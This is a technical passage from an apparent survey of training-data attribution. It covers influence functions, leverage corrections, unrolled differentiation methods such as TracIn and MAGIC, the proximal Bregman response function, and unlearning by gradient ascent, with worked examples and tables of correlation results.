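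Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend the leverage correction beyond least squares. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, one Newton step on the remaining data equals the influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ now also depends on the model's confidence on the example. The step is no longer exact, because the curvature changes as the parameters change, but it was usually close. They trained classifiers on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and refitted. Influence functions typically underestimated the change, while the sum of the corrected single-example estimates was close to it in nearly every case.

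The shortfall grew as the number of examples fell towards the number of parameters, and shrank under a strong penalty on large parameters. In one test, the training set included a mislabelled copy of a test image, the kind of example an auditor would want to find. Influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing the copy would change the prediction for the test image.

These results help explain why influence scores often rank removals well despite being too small. If the examples have similar leverage, the missing factor is nearly the same for all of them. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the factors differed enough that the influence scores ranked the removed subsets in the wrong order.

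### A zero derivative where deletion matters

Sundararajan and colleagues rejected plain gradients as a feature attribution method because they violate Sensitivity(a), as a small example shows. Let $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for $x$. But the function is flat after $x=1$, so its derivative at $x=2$ is zero and the gradient method gives $x$ a score of zero.

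For training data, the example's weight takes the place of $x$, and deletion is the baseline. Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$, starts at $\theta=0$, and is trained without a penalty on the single example $(x,y)=(1,3)$. Training to convergence reaches $\theta=3$ for any positive weight on the example, but leaves $\theta$ at 0 if the weight is zero. The prediction at $x=1$ therefore stays at 3 for every positive weight and drops to 0 only when the weight is zero. Because the trained model fits the example perfectly, the example's gradient is zero, and so is its influence score. Its leverage is 1, so the least-squares correction is $0/0$, which is undefined.

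This case is harder to repair than the ReLU one. Integrated gradients recover the rise in the ReLU function by adding up derivatives from the baseline to the input. Here the derivative is zero at every positive weight and the whole change is a jump at zero, so adding up derivatives still gives zero. A small penalty of $\tfrac12(0.01)\theta^2$ smooths out the jump. The prediction becomes $3w/(w+0.01)$, which is 2.97 at full weight. Deleting the example lowers the prediction by 2.97, but the influence estimate of that drop is about 0.029. The score is no longer zero, so it satisfies the axiom, but it is 101 times too small.

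Removing a perfectly fitted example doesn't always change the model. The example's gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, so if the remaining data still determine a unique optimum, that optimum is still $\hat\theta$. The zero score is then correct for the parameters and for any output computed from them. The score can be wrong when the remaining data leave some direction in parameter space undetermined, because the model's behavior along that direction depended on the deleted example.

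Large networks are often in that position. If a network fits its entire training set exactly under squared error, the gradient on every example is zero. With damping or a pseudoinverse in place of the missing inverse, every influence score is then zero for every output. Continuing to train the finished model without one example would also change nothing, because the remaining gradients are zero too. Retraining from the original initialisation without that example may well change the outputs, especially for photographs like those that Feldman and Zhang found to be memorised. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradients never quite reach zero, so in practice the scores of well-fitted examples are tiny instead of exactly zero.

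### Derivatives through a whole training run

Unrolled differentiation, introduced in the previous section, differentiates through the actual training run. It also gives the derivative of $F$ with respect to $w_i$ at weight one, but here $F$ is the output of the whole training procedure instead of the output at an optimum.

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, each step moves $\theta$ halfway towards the current target. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and visits P, with target 4, and then Q, with target 6, so $\theta$ goes to 2 and then to 4. The finished model fits P perfectly, so the inverse-Hessian formula, applied to the finished model, gives P a score of zero. If P's step has weight $w$, $\theta$ goes to $2w$ and then to $3+w$. The derivative of the final $\theta$ with respect to $w$ is 1, which is exactly how much lower the final $\theta$ is if training skips P.

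The two derivatives differ because they use P's gradient from different points in training. The inverse-Hessian formula uses the gradient at the finished model, where the error on P has vanished, while the derivative through training uses the gradient at the step where the model trained on P, when the error was still 4. Bae and colleagues point out in their paper on unrolled differentiation that the derivative through training can also reflect the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser's biases and when in the run the example appeared.

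Longer training can make the difference disappear, because the derivative through training can converge to the influence function, as the previous section described. In the model whose only example is $(1,3)$, again with steps that go halfway, the derivative falls from 1.5 after two steps to 0.03 after ten, because training gets close to 3 at any weight near one.

Differentiating through training does not guarantee Sensitivity(a) either. Suppose training consists of two visits to P, and each step at full weight moves the parameter all the way to the target. With weight $w$, the parameter goes from 0 to $4w$ and then to $8w-4w^2$. At $w=1$ the derivative is $8-8=0$, yet without P the parameter would have stayed at 0 instead of reaching 4. The final parameter is a smooth function of $w$ and is easy to differentiate exactly. The derivative misses P's effect because it describes only small changes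 around $w=1$, while removing P takes the weight to 0.

#### TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the test loss through training and credits an example with the changes at the steps that used it. If a step with learning rate $\eta_t$ uses example $i$, the test loss $\ell_{\text{test}}$ falls by approximately

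$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The practical version adds up such products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

TracIn can give a perfectly fitted example a non-zero score, since it uses gradients from earlier in the run. But the score is not the derivative of the final output, because TracIn has no term for how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. If we apply the same method to the prediction in the run with P and Q, P gets a credit of 2, the distance that $\theta$ moved at P's step. The derivative is 1, because Q's step then halved P's contribution.

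Bae and colleagues' SOURCE method accounts for the later steps approximately. It divides the training run into segments and, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, treats the gradients and the curvature as stationary and independent of each other within each segment. This takes much less computation than tracking every step.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by going backwards through the recorded training run. At each step, it calculates how the example weights affected the final output through that step's update, then passes the output's sensitivity back to the previous step. Summing these contributions over all steps gives the derivative for every training example at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that this one calculation yields predictions for the removal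 of any subset. However, each test output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

An exact derivative is useful only if the output changes smoothly with the weights. Ilyas and Engstrom require that doubling a small weight change roughly doubles its effect, and they acknowledge that many standard training routines don't meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise traces smoothness to the training configuration and finds that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This can violate the sensitivity axiom, because an example that appears only in those early steps gets no credit, even if deleting it would have changed the output.

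### Tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang first tested influence functions where the theory applies. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST digits, picked a test image the model misclassified, and deleted each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on the test loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

They then deliberately violated the assumptions by using a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST images. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and they needed damping to invert the Hessian. They deleted each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training from the final model for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. In a separate test, the predictions were large overestimates for a classifier whose loss had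 a kink, and computing the influence on a smoothed version of the loss brought the correlation to 0.95.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends and found that an exact Hessian was not enough to make the estimates accurate. Their smallest network classified flowers from the Iris dataset, and they could compute its Hessian exactly. They too measured the true effects by continuing training from the finished parameters. With weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the rank correlation between influence scores and true effects was 0.97, and without it the correlation was 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

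For larger networks they took the 40 most influential training images for a test image and retrained without each. These are the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
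| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The first row supports Koh and Liang's finding on a similar kind of network, so the dispute is about how far the finding generalises. Weight decay usually helped, but ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each number is based on only 40 training images, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

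On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the ground truth there was in doubt. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model on all the data for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large from extra training alone can hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of examples instead.

Most of these experiments deleted only examples with high influence scores. That can check whether the top of the ranking is right, but it can't reveal an example that scores zero and matters anyway. Basu and colleagues came closest to testing for such examples when they also deleted 100 MNIST images from around the 30th percentile of the scores. The correlation fell considerably for these images, though some drop is expected because scores in a narrow range are hard to rank.

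Two reassessments questioned the finding that influence functions are fragile. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that most of the mismatch arises because influence functions in networks estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures. The next section explains this difference. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and how researchers validate the scores, because they considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

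Since 2025, papers have described more specifically when influence estimates are accurate. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* still lists deep, non-convex models as an open challenge. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that convexity doesn't guarantee accurate magnitudes either, since the leverage factor can be large in a convex model with many parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom show that predictions can be accurate without convexity. When they removed random sets of 1% of the training data from a small image network on CIFAR-10, the test losses predicted by their method, MAGIC, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing.

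A first-order estimate can therefore work very well in a deep network if the derivative is exact and training is smooth. This suggests that many earlier failures came from poor approximations to the derivative. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because it predicts one run with a fixed seed, while the older methods estimate the average over runs. MAGIC's accuracy also fell when the share of examples removed rose to 20%, as expected for a linear estimate further from its starting point.

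The 1% tests are less informative about Sensitivity(a) than their correlations suggest. One per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, so wrongly assigning zero to one of them would hardly change the total.

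## The proximal Bregman response function

Influence scores for neural networks usually come from a modified version of the classical formula. Researchers evaluate the formula at a model whose training stopped before reaching a minimum, and they add damping to make the curvature matrix invertible. In 2022, Bae and colleagues identified the removal counterfactual that these scores estimate and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained model rather than retraining from scratch.

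### The objective and its three terms

Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters of the finished model, whether or not training has converged, and let $h(\theta,x)$ be the model's prediction for input $x$. The loss on example $j$ is $\ell_j(\theta)=L(h(\theta,x_j),y_j)$. The PBRF for example $i$ is

$$\theta_i(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\big(h(\theta,x_j),\,h(\theta^s,x_j)\big)-\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

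Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount of weight taken away, so $\varepsilon=1/n$ deletes the example. (In the previous section, $\varepsilon$ was the amount added.)

The subtracted loss favours parameters that fit example $i$ worse, which is how the objective undoes the example. The last term penalises movement away from the finished parameters, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set. It measures them with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For the loss on example $j$, with a new prediction $p$ and an old prediction $q$,

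$$D_j(p,q)=L(p,y_j)-L(q,y_j)-\nabla L(q,y_j)^\top(p-q),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $p=q$. The common losses are convex in the prediction even when they are not convex in the network's parameters.

With half the squared error as the loss,

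$$D_j(p,q)=\tfrac12(p-y_j)^2-\tfrac12(q-y_j)^2-(q-y_j)(p-q)=\tfrac12(p-q)^2 .$$

The target $y_j$ has dropped out. Suppose the target is 5, the finished model predicts 3, and the new model predicts 4. The loss falls from 2 to 0.5, so ordinary training would favour the new model. The divergence instead penalises the new model by 0.5 because its prediction has moved away from 3. The first term is therefore the training error on a dataset whose targets are the finished model's own predictions. Bae and colleagues note that the same holds for cross-entropy. If the finished model gives a photograph labelled "wolf" a 70% probability of being a wolf, the divergence is smallest when the new model also gives it 70%.

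Example $i$ appears both among the divergences and in the subtracted loss, and at full deletion most of its contribution cancels. Write $p_j$ and $p_j^s$ for the new and old predictions on example $j$, and $g_i$ for the derivative of the loss on example $i$ at its old prediction. Substituting the definition of $D_i$ with $\varepsilon=1/n$ leaves, up to a constant,

$$\frac1n\sum_{j\neq i}D_j(p_j,p_j^s)-\frac1n\,g_i^\top(p_i-p_i^s)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

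The PBRF gives the prediction on the deleted example a constant push away from its target and penalises any resulting changes in the other $n-1$ predictions.

#### Models that have not converged

If training stops early, the model can still learn from every example. Deleting one example and continuing training then changes the model mainly by improving its fit to the others. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier that separates points in a plane. Continuing training without one corner point moved the whole boundary to fit the remaining points, while the influence estimate changed the boundary only locally.

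The PBRF avoids the problem by using an objective that the finished model already minimises. At $\varepsilon=0$ only the divergences and the movement penalty remain. Both are non-negative and equal zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ minimises the objective however badly it fits the original targets. Any movement away from $\theta^s$ when $\varepsilon>0$ therefore comes from the subtracted loss.

### From the objective to the damped influence function

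The derivation follows the same steps as the classical one, with a different curvature matrix. Let $J_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of the prediction on example $j$ with respect to the parameters. The gradient of the first term is

$$\frac1n\sum_j J_j^\top\big[\nabla L(p_j,y_j)-\nabla L(p_j^s,y_j)\big],$$

which is zero at $\theta^s$. Differentiating once more gives two kinds of terms. One kind multiplies the network's own second derivatives by the bracket, and vanishes at $\theta^s$ because the bracket is zero there. The other kind adds up to

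$$G=\frac1n\sum_j J_j^\top H_jJ_j,$$

where $H_j$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. This is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Textbooks usually present it as an approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the network's second derivatives. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that here it is exact: $G$ is the true Hessian of the Bregman term at the finished model.

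At the minimum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $(G+\lambda I)\frac{d\theta_i}{d\varepsilon}=\nabla\ell_i(\theta^s)$. For a measured output $f$, the first-order estimate of deletion is therefore

$$f(\theta_i(1/n))-f(\theta^s)\approx\frac1n\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^s).$$

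This is the damped influence function that practitioners were already using. The classical derivation needed a minimum of the training loss and an invertible Hessian, and this one needs neither. If the loss is convex in the prediction, any positive $\lambda$ makes $G+\lambda I$ invertible. Bae and colleagues reach the same formula by replacing the network with its tangent and the loss with a quadratic. (Their printed quadratic lacks the factor of ½ that the result requires.)

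The formula is still only a derivative at $\varepsilon=0$. Choi and colleagues caution that it may be inaccurate at the actual deletion weight, and that more than one set of parameters may be optimal at that weight.

For least squares, if the finished model is the unique optimum and there is no damping, minimising the deletion objective above gives exactly the LOO result from the previous section, including the division by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. The PBRF therefore agrees with retraining. The linearised influence estimate lacks that division, so it underestimates both.

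### Five differences between retraining and an influence estimate

For neural networks, Bae and colleagues go from LOO retraining to a practical influence estimate in five steps that each change one thing.

They first replace a cold start, from the original initialisation, with a warm start, from the finished model. When many parameter settings minimise the loss, the one that training reaches depends on where it begins. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest its starting point, so the two starts lead to different minima. They call this difference the warm-start gap.

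The second step adds the penalty on moving away from the finished parameters, and the resulting difference is the proximity gap. Damping in the influence formula has the same effect as this penalty. For quadratic losses, early stopping also acts much like such a penalty, so Bae and colleagues suggest reading the result as what gradient descent would do in a limited number of steps from the finished model.

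The third step replaces the training loss with the Bregman term, which turns the objective into the PBRF and produces the non-convergence gap. The fourth step linearises the PBRF, which produces the linearisation error. The fifth step produces the solver error by approximating the inverse of the curvature matrix, because large networks have too many parameters to calculate it exactly.

To measure the steps, Bae and colleagues trained each model on all its data and then deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. The cold-start runs began at the original initialisation and lasted one and a half times as long as the first training run, with the same order of batches for the first part. The other optimisations started at the finished model and ran for half as long as the original training. The size of a step is the average distance between the outputs of the models before and after it,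 taken over the training set. Here are some of the results:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network (MLP), Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
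| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The models' outputs are on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In most rows the three gaps are far larger than the two errors, but on the Concrete data the proximity gap is barely larger than the solver error. The transformer, the only language model in the set, has a linearisation error about a sixth of its smallest gap, so the case for ignoring the errors is weaker there.

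Bae and colleagues also varied the conditions for an MLP trained on a tenth of MNIST. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, but depth had no strong effect, contrary to Basu and colleagues' report. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap. More damping shrank both errors but widened the proximity gap, so someone who increases damping until the estimate is accurate also moves further from the question of what retraining would do.

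#### Gaps and errors

Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps because each separates the correct answers to two different questions. For example, a warm-started model answers a different question from a cold-started one, rather than being a failed attempt at it. They use "errors" for the effects of linearisation and the solver because both are meant to compute the PBRF and miss it slightly.

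The argument is most convincing for non-convergence. If someone asks what an example contributed, the benefit of training longer on the other examples isn't part of the answer, so a reference that includes it is a poor one. For the other two gaps, the argument depends on what the user wanted to know. A user who asks what a model would have been like without a photograph is asking about a cold start, so the warm-start gap is an error. Damping was added to make a matrix invertible, and although it can be part of a well-defined question, few users would think to ask that question.

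### How closely the estimates follow the PBRF

A large gap in the table doesn't necessarily affect the ranking of examples, because extra training can leave the differences between them intact. Bae and colleagues therefore also correlated influence estimates with the change in test loss under each kind of removal. These are the Pearson correlations and the Spearman rank correlations for five networks trained on MNIST:

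| Removal and measure | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

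The estimates are almost uninformative about a cold start but follow the PBRF closely by Pearson correlation. The rank correlations are weaker, especially LeNet's 0.52. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the small ones are in the wrong order. This matters for the sensitivity axiom because the doubtful cases are the examples with effects close to zero.

The sample is also only 20 deletions, so a rank correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The paper's appendix gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what looks like the same cold-start comparison with the MLP. Either number supports the claim that influence scores don't predict cold-start retraining, but I wouldn't treat the negative sign as meaningful.

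The scores also agree with the PBRF when they are computed with the ordinary Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix. For four MLPs, Bae and colleagues found Pearson correlations with the PBRF between 0.85 and 0.98, and rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.88.

### Language models and groups of examples

Retraining a large language model without one document takes too much compute even as a check, so the PBRF soon became a substitute reference. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They describe the counterfactual as adding a copy of a training sequence instead of removing one. This only reverses the sign of a first-order estimate.

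Their method, EK-FAC, approximates the curvature matrix one layer at a time and in a form that is easy to invert. To test it, they computed the PBRF for 500 random training examples on several small datasets, running the optimiser until it converged, and compared the results with EK-FAC's estimates. They repeated this with ten choices of test example. They ran a similar test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five prompts with completions. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, a much slower standard solver, and both matched it better than a plain product of gradients.

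For the language model, the reference was approximate. Grosse and colleagues ran many optimisation steps on the PBRF objective but say they can't be confident of solving it accurately at that size. They report no such test for their three larger models. They also leave open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, and expect it to miss changes such as complex circuits forming or the model's internal representations being rearranged globally.

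This limits what one can conclude from a low score. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. With the order reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. This is evidence about how the finished model would respond locally to a small change in the sequence's weight, but it doesn't establish that a model trained without any such sequences would behave the same way.

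Choi and colleagues (2026) use the PBRF as a reference for removing groups of training examples. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influence scores, but they note that this sum can be near zero even when the members have large effects in opposite directions. For each of three models, they solved the PBRF for the removal of 100 random groups and measured the change in loss on 100 test examples. Each group contained 30% of the training data for a logistic regression on pictures of dogs and fish, 10% for an MLP on MNIST, and 1% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

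The sums ranked the groups well but predicted the size of the changes less accurately. The errors tended to be larger when the members' scores varied more. Choi and colleagues then multiplied each sum by a single factor to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. This improved the median $R^2$, a measure of how well the predicted changes match the reference, on all three models. Splitting each group into two clusters, each with its own factor, raised it further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for the ResNet. Since the reference was the PBRF, these figures don't show how well either estimate would predict retraining.

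### The objection that the reference fits the method

Wei and colleagues, whose *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* (2024) proposes further training as the reference instead, object that Bae and colleagues tailored the PBRF objective to influence functions. The derivation supports this, since the movement penalty corresponds to the damping, and the Bregman term makes the finished model optimal and supplies the Gauss-Newton matrix. Because the influence score is the derivative of the PBRF, a high correlation between them shows only that the PBRF is close to linear over one example's weight and that the solver works. Both results are useful and could have turned out otherwise, but they don't show that the PBRF is the right way to define removal.

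Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications of influence functions don't require LOO retraining. To support this, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the examples by how much removing each would affect the model's loss on that same example. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions did about as well.

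The reply works for someone cleaning a dataset, who needs a list of suspicious examples and can check each label by eye. But the experiment compared the rankings only with random selection, so it doesn't show that the PBRF finds wrong labels better than retraining would, or better than listing the examples with the highest loss. Finding wrong labels also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular photograph affected the model.

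### Sensitivity under the PBRF

With the PBRF as the removal counterfactual, Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for example $i$ whenever $f(\theta_i(1/n))\neq f(\theta^s)$. This compares the finished model with a nearby one, so the definition doesn't depend on random variation between training runs. In practice, the result still varies somewhat with the optimiser and number of steps chosen to solve the objective for a network.

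Like the classical influence function, the linearised score can violate this axiom, for example when the measured output is the squared error on a test point that the model predicts exactly.

The PBRF assigns zero effect to some examples that might matter a great deal under retraining. If the finished model fits example $i$ exactly under squared error, then $g_i=0$ and the push in the deletion objective disappears. The remaining terms are smallest at $\theta^s$, so deleting the example changes no output at any positive damping. This holds even if the network fits the example only because it memorised it. The influence function is also zero for such examples, as the previous section showed, and solving the PBRF without linearising it doesn't change that.

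Such an example is not necessarily a null player. Suppose we delete a second example that the model fits badly from the same objective. The model's parameters then change, and if example $i$ is still in the data, its divergence term penalizes changes to the model's prediction on $i$. The presence of $i$ can therefore affect the result, so Sensitivity(b) doesn't require its score to be zero.

The PBRF also doesn't depend on the history of training. Two runs that end at the same parameters have the same PBRF for every example, even if one run trained on the example only at the start and the other only at the end. The formula also works for examples that the model never trained on. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses it to score texts by how strongly they express a concept, then uses the scores to steer a language model's outputs. Whether a text was in the training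 data doesn't matter for steering, but it is the first thing to establish for attribution.

#### The effect of damping

Whether an example has an effect can also depend on $\lambda$. Along each principal direction of $G$, the damped formula divides the product of the two gradients' components by that direction's curvature plus $\lambda$. Low damping gives most weight to directions in which the training predictions barely change. As $\lambda$ grows, the directions count more equally, and the score shrinks towards zero unless one rescales it. Dixon and colleagues note that in the limit the score reduces to plain gradient similarity.

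Contributions from different directions can cancel at one value of $\lambda$ and not at another. Take a linear model with two parameters, where the curvature is 3 along the first and 1 along the second. Let the training example have the input $(1,1)$ and an error of 1, and let the measured output be the prediction at $(2,-1)$. Apart from the factor $1/n$, the score is

$$\frac{2}{3+\lambda}-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

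Without damping this is −1/3, at $\lambda=1$ it is zero, and at $\lambda=3$ it is 1/12. Under squared error the exact PBRF also changes sign at $\lambda=1$. Deleting the example can therefore lower the prediction, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the example.

The damping constant has no standard value. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their models and 0.01 for the transformer. Grosse and colleagues set it separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature. A statement that an example has no effect under the PBRF is therefore incomplete unless it gives the damping. A tolerance for "no effect" chosen at one level of damping can't simply be reused at another, because with enough damping every example falls within it.

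## Removal by fine-tuning the finished model

People who want to remove an example from a finished model usually take further training steps rather than solve the PBRF objective. They can raise the model's loss on the example (gradient ascent), train the model to give a different answer for the example while also training it on the other data, or continue ordinary training without the example.

The model that predicts a single number $\theta$ shows how the results differ. Its targets are 1, 2 and 3, and its loss is half the squared error. The finished model predicts 2, and retraining without the third example gives 1.5. Now start from 2 and take steps of size 0.1:

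- Gradient ascent uses only the third example. Each step multiplies the distance from its target by 1.1, so $\theta=3-1.1^k$ after $k$ steps.
- Relabelling changes the third target, here to 0, and trains on the average loss over all three examples.
- Continued training uses the average loss over the first two examples.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | Relabelling with 0 | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
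| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| 20 | −3.73 | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Limit | none | 1 | 1.5 |

Gradient ascent passes the retrained value of 1.5 between the fourth and fifth steps and keeps going, so its result depends on the number and size of the steps. Doubling the step size gives 0.51 after five steps instead of 1.39. The other two operations converge, and in this example the step size and step count only determine how close they get to their limits. In a neural network with many minima, those settings can also determine which minimum the model reaches.

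Gradient ascent also doesn't use the other data. If the dataset had 1,001 examples with a mean of 2, deleting one with target 3 and retraining would give 1.999, but five ascent steps would still give 1.39. One remedy combines ascent on the example with ordinary training on the full dataset. For the original dataset, if both use the same weight, the example's two terms cancel and $\theta$ settles at 1.5. If the ascent term has twice that weight, $\theta$ settles at 0.

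### Untraining and unlearning

We need a reference model to judge whether fine-tuning has removed too much or too little. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have used "unlearning" for two goals with different reference models. Let $\mathcal D$ be the training data, $S$ the examples to remove (the forget set), and $A$ the training algorithm, including its randomness.

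- **Untraining** $S$ means producing a model that is indistinguishable, in distribution, from $A(\mathcal D\setminus S)$, a model retrained without those examples.
- **Unlearning** a behaviour means producing a model that is indistinguishable from $A(\mathcal D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behaviour and $S$ is only a representative part of it.

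For untraining, they adopt an existing definition of "indistinguishable" with two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For any set of possible parameters, the probability that the fine-tuned model's parameters are in the set must be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability that the retrained model's are, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Their definition of unlearning is a sketch that doesn't specify how to measure closeness.

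They illustrate the difference with a classifier of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model that has untrained these three examples still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. A model that has unlearned circles and stars fails on all of them.

Attributing a model's behaviour to particular examples requires comparing it with a model retrained without them, which is the reference for untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if the model hasn't memorised any of the examples in the forget set, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model as it is. Gradient ascent, however, changes the model whenever the example's gradient is non-zero. If a dataset contains hundreds of photographs of wolves in snow, running ascent on one of them can stop the model from recognising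 it. A model retrained without that photograph would still classify it correctly, so the failure after ascent is poor evidence that the photograph mattered.

Ascent can overshoot the unlearning reference too. A model that has never seen a wolf still has a finite loss on the photograph, but ascent doesn't stop when it reaches that loss. On other inputs, ascent may change the model too little. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding by Li and colleagues (2025, not the clothing classifier paper) that language models stopped producing the targeted text after ascent but still produced paraphrases of it.

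### Gradient ascent as an attribution method

Gradient ascent could still rank training data correctly even if it overshoots. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, tested this for whole datasets with a method they call UnTrac. It starts from the trained model and goes through one training dataset in batches, updating the parameters by

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_{t-1}),$$

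where $z_t$ is the batch and $L$ the loss. This is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed. The dataset's score is the resulting increase in loss on a test dataset. By default, UnTrac stops after one pass with a batch size of one, and it uses no retained data. It replaces the plain step above with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients.

UnTrac needs a separate run for every training dataset. UnTrac-Inv instead runs gradient ascent once, on the test dataset, and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. This approximates UnTrac for small changes because the first-order effect of a step is a product of the two datasets' gradients, whichever dataset the step uses. With one step on a single batch of all the examples, the two first-order scores are the same. The approximation gets worse as the run gets longer, so UnTrac-Inv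 takes only five steps, each on all 256 test examples.

#### Tests against retraining

To get the ground truth, Isonuma and Titov left out each dataset in turn, trained a model on the rest, and compared its test loss with that of the full model. They kept the number of training steps the same, because otherwise removing a large dataset would also shorten training and exaggerate that dataset's influence.

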